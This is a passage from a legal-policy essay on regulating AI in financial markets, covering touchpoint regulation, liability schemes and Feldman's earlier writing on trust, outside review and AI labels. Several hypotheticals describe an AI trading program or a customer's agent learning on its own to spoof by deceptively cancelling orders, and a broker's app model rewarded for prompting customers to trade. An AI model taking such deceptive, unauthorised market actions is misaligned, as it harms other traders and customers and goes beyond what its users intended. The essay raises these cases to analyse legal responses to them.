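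Choudhuri criticises the FAIRR bill for penalising deployers who could not have foreseen what a model would do. Under the alternative plan, regulators would audit AI at places such as trading firms and exchanges, and try to catch deceptive outputs before they spread. Liability would depend on the system's purpose, design and autonomy, how predictable the harm was, and how closely people supervised the system. A company would face strict liability if it prepared the registration statement for its initial public offering using an autonomous system that lacked meaningful safeguards. If AI only helped to draft a routine disclosure under close supervision, a claimant would have to prove scienter.

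Both examples are close to existing law. The company is already strictly liable under section 11, so the change would mainly affect underwriters and experts, who could lose their defence of reasonable care. Rule 10b-5 already requires scienter for routine disclosures. The difficult cases are in the middle of the scale, and Choudhuri doesn't say what the SEC should have to prove against a firm whose trading program learned to spoof on its own. The audits might also miss the brokerage app, because its alerts deceive nobody. Choudhuri also suggests requiring human authorisation for significant transactions in client accounts, but this would not help much with the app, because its customers approve every trade themselves.

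### Whether anyone can find the touchpoints

Feldman and Stein claim that AI's activity is too diffuse for the law's present targets. If so, regulators may also struggle to identify the points where a rule should apply under their proposal. The abstract does not address this objection.

Current practice suggests that firms do have difficulty identifying where they use AI. On February 19, 2026, the US Treasury released the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) describes as non-binding "soft law". More than 100 financial institutions took part in developing it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. Many of its 230 control objectives, which cover matters such as data, testing, monitoring and outside suppliers, involve assigning an owner and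 keeping evidence for auditors, but a bank can only assign an owner to a system it knows it has. FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* identifies this as the challenge for most institutions, because the framework is based on the assumption that they already know where their AI is.

Although the framework is voluntary, *AI in the Crosshairs*, a commentary by the law firm Taft, warns that it could become a standard for evaluating financial companies. A company that ignored the framework might have a harder time arguing that it had acted reasonably, whether under a negligence rule or a defence like the one in the 2023 FAIRR bill.

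A regulator doesn't need a complete inventory of AI to choose a touchpoint. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule that Knight broke, applies where a broker's orders enter the market, whether they come from a person, a fixed program or a learning system. The rule is probably the best existing model for what Feldman and Stein propose, although it predates their article by more than a decade and puts the duty on a firm. It suggests that touchpoints work best at a boundary everyone must cross, where crossing leaves a record. In the app example, the broker's choice of a model's reward is more important, but it happens inside the firm and is much harder to observe.

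### Who would bear the duty

A capacity cannot pay a fine or change its behaviour in response to one, so each duty at a touchpoint must still fall on a person or a firm. For example, Interactive Brokers let an unregistered employee run a team of about 20 unregistered people and approve updates to an algorithm in its securities finance business, with no registered person directly involved. The firm accepted a censure and a $475,000 fine, according to Risk Management Magazine's *How Regulatory Enforcement Is Shaping AI Compliance on Wall Street* (2026). The problem arose at something very like a touchpoint, the approval of a change to the software.

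Feldman and Stein's third part, types of players, suggests that they accept this. If so, their proposal changes what triggers a duty but still places that duty on people and firms. The proposal is then a smaller departure from the entity and individual pathways than the abstract implies, and a more practical one. Rauterberg similarly favours rules that shape the market in advance over sanctions aimed at particular individuals, and such rules also need someone to follow them.

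The reach of the duty could be new. A less noticed section of the 2023 FAIRR bill would have let the regulator examine services that other companies perform for housing finance firms such as Fannie Mae "to the same extent" as if the firms had done the work themselves on their own premises. Oversight would have followed the activity to whoever performed it, which is close to treating AI as a capacity, although the section applied to services of every kind. Investors have also looked beyond the firms they deal with. In 2019, an investor sued the developer of an autonomous trading system after losing millions, in what the Congressional Research Service calls the first known case of its kind.

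Customers who run their own agents are a harder case. If a retail investor told an agent to make money and the agent spoofed, the 2023 FAIRR bill would treat the investor as a deployer, with the same presumed intent as a bank. The Cato Institute argues that even an individual user can usually handle the legal risk more cheaply than the model's provider, because legal advice about "a known and specific activity" costs less than a programme to prevent every possible violation. But this investor doesn't know the activity, because the agent chose it. A rule that distinguished between types of players could require little of the customer and more of the broker, which can monitor orders on their way to the market for suspicious patterns of cancellation.

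## How the article relates to Feldman's earlier work on trust

When a broker monitors its customers' orders, outsiders benefit only if the monitoring works, and they usually can't check whether it does. Feldman had been writing about problems of this kind since 2018, mostly outside finance, and Stein co-wrote one of the articles.

### The 2018 essay

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman (2018) argued that both trust and distrust would be critical as AI spread through society. According to the essay's abstract, which appears in barnoldlaw's blog post *Legal Automation* (2018), people who trust AI too little miss out on what it can do, while people with "blind expectations" are badly let down when it falls short. Feldman wanted society to tolerate the ambiguity between these extremes, partly to avoid unrest and upheaval.

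Suppose a program that reads X-rays is right in 95 cases out of 100. A patient who refuses to use it loses the benefit of those 95 readings, and a patient who never questions it may suffer from the other five. The sensible attitude is somewhere in between, but it requires some idea of when the program goes wrong, which few patients could work out for themselves.

The essay grew out of a "threatcasting" exercise at the Army Cyber Institute, in which participants imagined how an enemy might use data as a weapon. According to UC Law SF, Feldman described a public health emergency that began in Asia, disrupted American health care and made people distrust information from the government. Some groups then turned to unreliable or ill-intentioned sources. The school notes that the essay appeared 18 months before COVID-19, although the imagined emergency began with corrupted data and involved no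 virus. An outbreak from Asia was a familiar scenario after SARS, so the forecast about distrust is more impressive. The Hash Crash was nearly the reverse, because the hackers relied on people and programs trusting the Associated Press.

Feldman proposed three general principles for regulating AI and for property rights in it. The abstract doesn't name them, but a passage that UC Law SF quotes probably states one, that AI systems "should be subject to review entirely outside the system itself", by an industry or public body. Feldman compared this to the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. She might never understand how a company makes an interchangeable biologic, a drug derived from living cells that a pharmacist can substitute for the original, but she might still trust the FDA.

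Feldman wrote that outside review was essential for "adequate trust and distrust". Distrust matters because approval is informative only if the reviewer also rejects some systems. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems are dangerous. A reviewer who approves all of them tells the public nothing, since an approved system still has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A reviewer who rejects 15 of the dangerous ones and approves the rest cuts that chance to 5 in 85, or about 6%. People can then reasonably trust an approved system more and a rejected one less, without understanding how either works.

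### Secrecy and property rights

A reviewer also needs access to the system, which its owner may want to keep secret. According to UC Law SF's summary of her 2019 work on competition and AI, Feldman proposed giving companies a shorter period of legal protection for AI-generated works, enforced through regulatory approval, if they opened themselves to the regulator. She partly modelled this on the data rights that drug companies get from the FDA, which temporarily stop competitors from relying on the original company's test results. The proposal fits the essay's interest in regulation and property, though it may not have been one of the three principles.

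She also had doubts about patents. The usual twenty-year term is "an eternity for AI", and the limited disclosure that software patents require may not satisfy the public when a method decides whether somebody gets a loan. She expected policy makers and the public to want someone to examine how the method works.

The trade would be harder to arrange for a trading firm than for a drug company. A drug company can't sell a drug without FDA approval, so the agency has something valuable to offer in exchange for the data. The SEC generally doesn't approve trading models before firms use them. A firm that already keeps its strategy secret would gain little from a few years of formal protection, unless the law first required approval for access to the market.

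### Health care as a model

Feldman, Aldana and Stein (2019) developed the comparison with medicine in *Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Space*. Many people are uneasy about "black box" AI, meaning systems that reach decisions in ways nobody can follow. Feldman and colleagues replied that medicine is also partly a black box, yet most people have little difficulty trusting their lives to treatments they don't understand. Aspirin is a good example, though the article's abstract doesn't mention it. Bayer sold it for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main mechanism in 1971.

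They concluded that the ways people come to trust medicine are useful models for AI. According to UC Law SF, the article also suggested standards that a government body could set. Developers might have to document a dataset's purpose, intended use and potential misuse, along with any ethical or legal concerns. Other standards would cover the accuracy, completeness and archiving of information, and conflicts between saving money with AI and giving patients or consumers good care.

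The last of these would carry over easily to finance. A broker that replaces human advisers with a cheap model faces much the same conflict as a hospital that replaces specialists with one. The standards for data might have helped with Peterson and Nolette's hypothetical trading agent, which learned from an outdated version of the US Code, because someone documenting its training data might have noticed the date.

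But finance often can't test AI the way medicine tests drugs, by giving one group of patients the drug and another a placebo, then counting how many recover. A trading program's effects depend on what other programs are doing, as the Flash Crash demonstrated, so testing one program in isolation may be a poor guide to how it will behave in the market. In lending, a bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. In *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, Dwork and Minow (2022) list this lack of "ground truth", a known right answer to compare a system's results with, among the sources of distrust in AI. They also doubt that transparency and participation, which build trust in other institutions, work for AI. That makes an expert outside reviewer more necessary, though the reviewer's job remains difficult.

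The model also depends on people trusting the reviewer. In written testimony to a US Senate committee, Ramachandran (2025) described an "inflection point" over whether patients and doctors could keep trusting the FDA blindly. Ramachandran cited longstanding concerns about the rigour of its approval standards and industry conflicts of interest. If one agency's approval is the main reason to trust hundreds of AI systems, a loss of confidence in the agency affects all of them, including the good ones.

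### From trust to touchpoints

Neither the abstract of Feldman and Stein's finance article nor UC Law SF's summary mentions trust, so the continuity between the works is a matter of interpretation. Stein's part in the health care article is the strongest link. The wording is also similar. In 2018 Feldman wrote of trusting "the capacity of AI systems" so that society could "soar to new heights". Four years later she and Stein classed AI as a capacity and compared it to the power of flight. The similarity may be accidental, since "capacity" in the 2018 essay seems to mean only ability.

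The school's summary explains the three parts of touchpoint regulation. Touchpoints are the places where AI "most tangibly interacts with the broader financial system". The types of evil are the planned, predictable and unpredictable harms that Gensler credited to Stein and her co-author. The players are users, intermediaries and creators of AI, and Feldman and Stein acknowledge that a creator may reasonably be able to predict harms that a user can't.

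This changes how one would classify the harm from the brokerage app that prompts customers to trade. A conflict of interest causes that harm, but the type of evil depends on what each player could foresee. The broker could have predicted excessive trading because it rewarded the model for trades. The software company perhaps could have too, if it knew about the reward, but the customers probably couldn't.

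The earlier works and the finance article are mainly about different problems. In the essay and the health care article, people don't know how far to rely on a system. In the finance article, it is hard to hold anyone legally responsible for what a system does. The second problem can arise without the first. The firm whose program learns to cancel its orders has good reason to trust it, because it makes money. The people it harms are other traders, who never decided whether to trust it and may not know it exists. Better-informed trust among users would not help them, so market manipulation needs something like the 2022 approach.

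Trust matters more in the brokerage app, where the customer does have a choice. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust may be justified when there is good reason to believe that someone is using a system in ways that conflict with a person's interests. The app fits that description, even though every alert it sends is accurate. Feldman's essay also allows for this kind of distrust, but customers would first have to learn what the broker rewards the model for doing.

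The purpose of law also differs. In Feldman's work on trust, law should give people good reason to be confident in AI so that society can use it, and law fails if people reject systems that would have helped them. Touchpoint regulation is meant to govern AI's effects on markets, and it could succeed whether or not the public likes AI. The difference is smaller in practice, because protecting investors also gives them a reason to invest.

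The 2018 essay allows for industry or public reviewers, and the health care article suggests a government body. The abstract and summary of the finance article don't specify a reviewer. An outside reviewer would fit the scheme well, especially for harms that are unpredictable at first. Suppose a reviewer tests programs from 50 trading firms and finds that three have learned to cancel orders deceptively. It could warn the other 47 firms, which could then no longer call that behaviour unforeseeable. Outside review would therefore improve safety and make it easier to show that a firm had been careless. Choudhuri's proposed audits at market touchpoints come close to this combination.

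Feldman's remarks from the same period also bear on whether the finance article's examples involve AI. At a November 2018 hearing, according to the transcript in the FTC's *Competition and Consumer Protection in the 21st Century* (2018), she called an algorithm "a relatively simple beast", any series of steps that a computer performs on input data. She said that most people who talk about AI mean machine learning, which generally uses past data to train a model to make predictions. By her distinction, the programs at fault in the Flash Crash and at Knight Capital were algorithms and not AI.

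### Verification in "Robin's Rules of Order for AI"

Feldman returned to trust in *Robin's Rules of Order for AI*, a set of principles on her institute's website that cites a 2025 study and so dates from that year or later. She says that without verification, society can't develop the trust it needs to benefit from AI. She is mainly concerned here with what people see and hear online, and wants them to know where the material came from and how far AI generated or altered it. She names two models for this, the Good Housekeeping seal of approval, which an American magazine awards to consumer products, and the FDA's quality control.

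In her book *AI Versus IP*, Feldman (2025) proposes a small box like the Nutrition Facts label on packaged food. A certification body would provide information on sources and methods and leave consumers to judge whether the content is true. This is a change from the 2018 essay, in which citizens rely on the FDA's verdict because they can't assess a drug themselves. The FDA can keep an unsafe drug off the market, whereas a nutrition label leaves the choice to the shopper. Feldman's models therefore support two different policies, and a dangerous trading program seems to call for the stricter one.

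The rules barely mention finance. Banks come up only in a passage about the year 2000, when experts feared that a date error would disable cash machines and perhaps cause a run on banks. But the idea of a label fits securities law fairly well. The SEC reviews the disclosures in a registration statement without deciding whether the shares are a good investment, which is close to what Feldman wants for information. A label on an AI trading agent could show customers what goal its developer trained it for, who earns money from its trades and how it performed in a simulated crash.

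A label for online content would have helped less in the Hash Crash. The false report was not AI-generated, as far as anyone knows, and it came from the Associated Press's real account. A label that identified only the account would have made the report look more reliable. For a label to help, the Associated Press would have needed to sign its reports with a digital key that the hackers didn't have, and trading programs would have needed to ignore unsigned reports.

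Another of Feldman's rules may matter more to ordinary investors. She warns that AI's human-like language can lull people into trusting its responses. A chatbot that recommends a share in a friendly voice could have more influence than a plain alert with the same information, and a label on the share price wouldn't change that.

Finance also has long experience with private seals, some of it bad. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers, gave top grades to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. Good Housekeeping has a stronger reason to be careful, since it promises a refund or replacement if a product with its seal proves defective within a set period. Auditors are also private verifiers, and after the Enron fraud, Congress created the PCAOB, the board Stein later joined, to inspect their work. A private seal for financial AI would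 probably need similar public oversight.

It would also need evidence to inspect. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Governance in Financial Services* found that the financial sector is better than industry as a whole at keeping an inventory of its AI uses, but its confidence in producing auditable evidence was only 21%, against 22% across all industries. A reviewer who relied on firms' own records would often find too little and would have to test the systems directly, as Rauterberg and his co-authors did with their simulated market.
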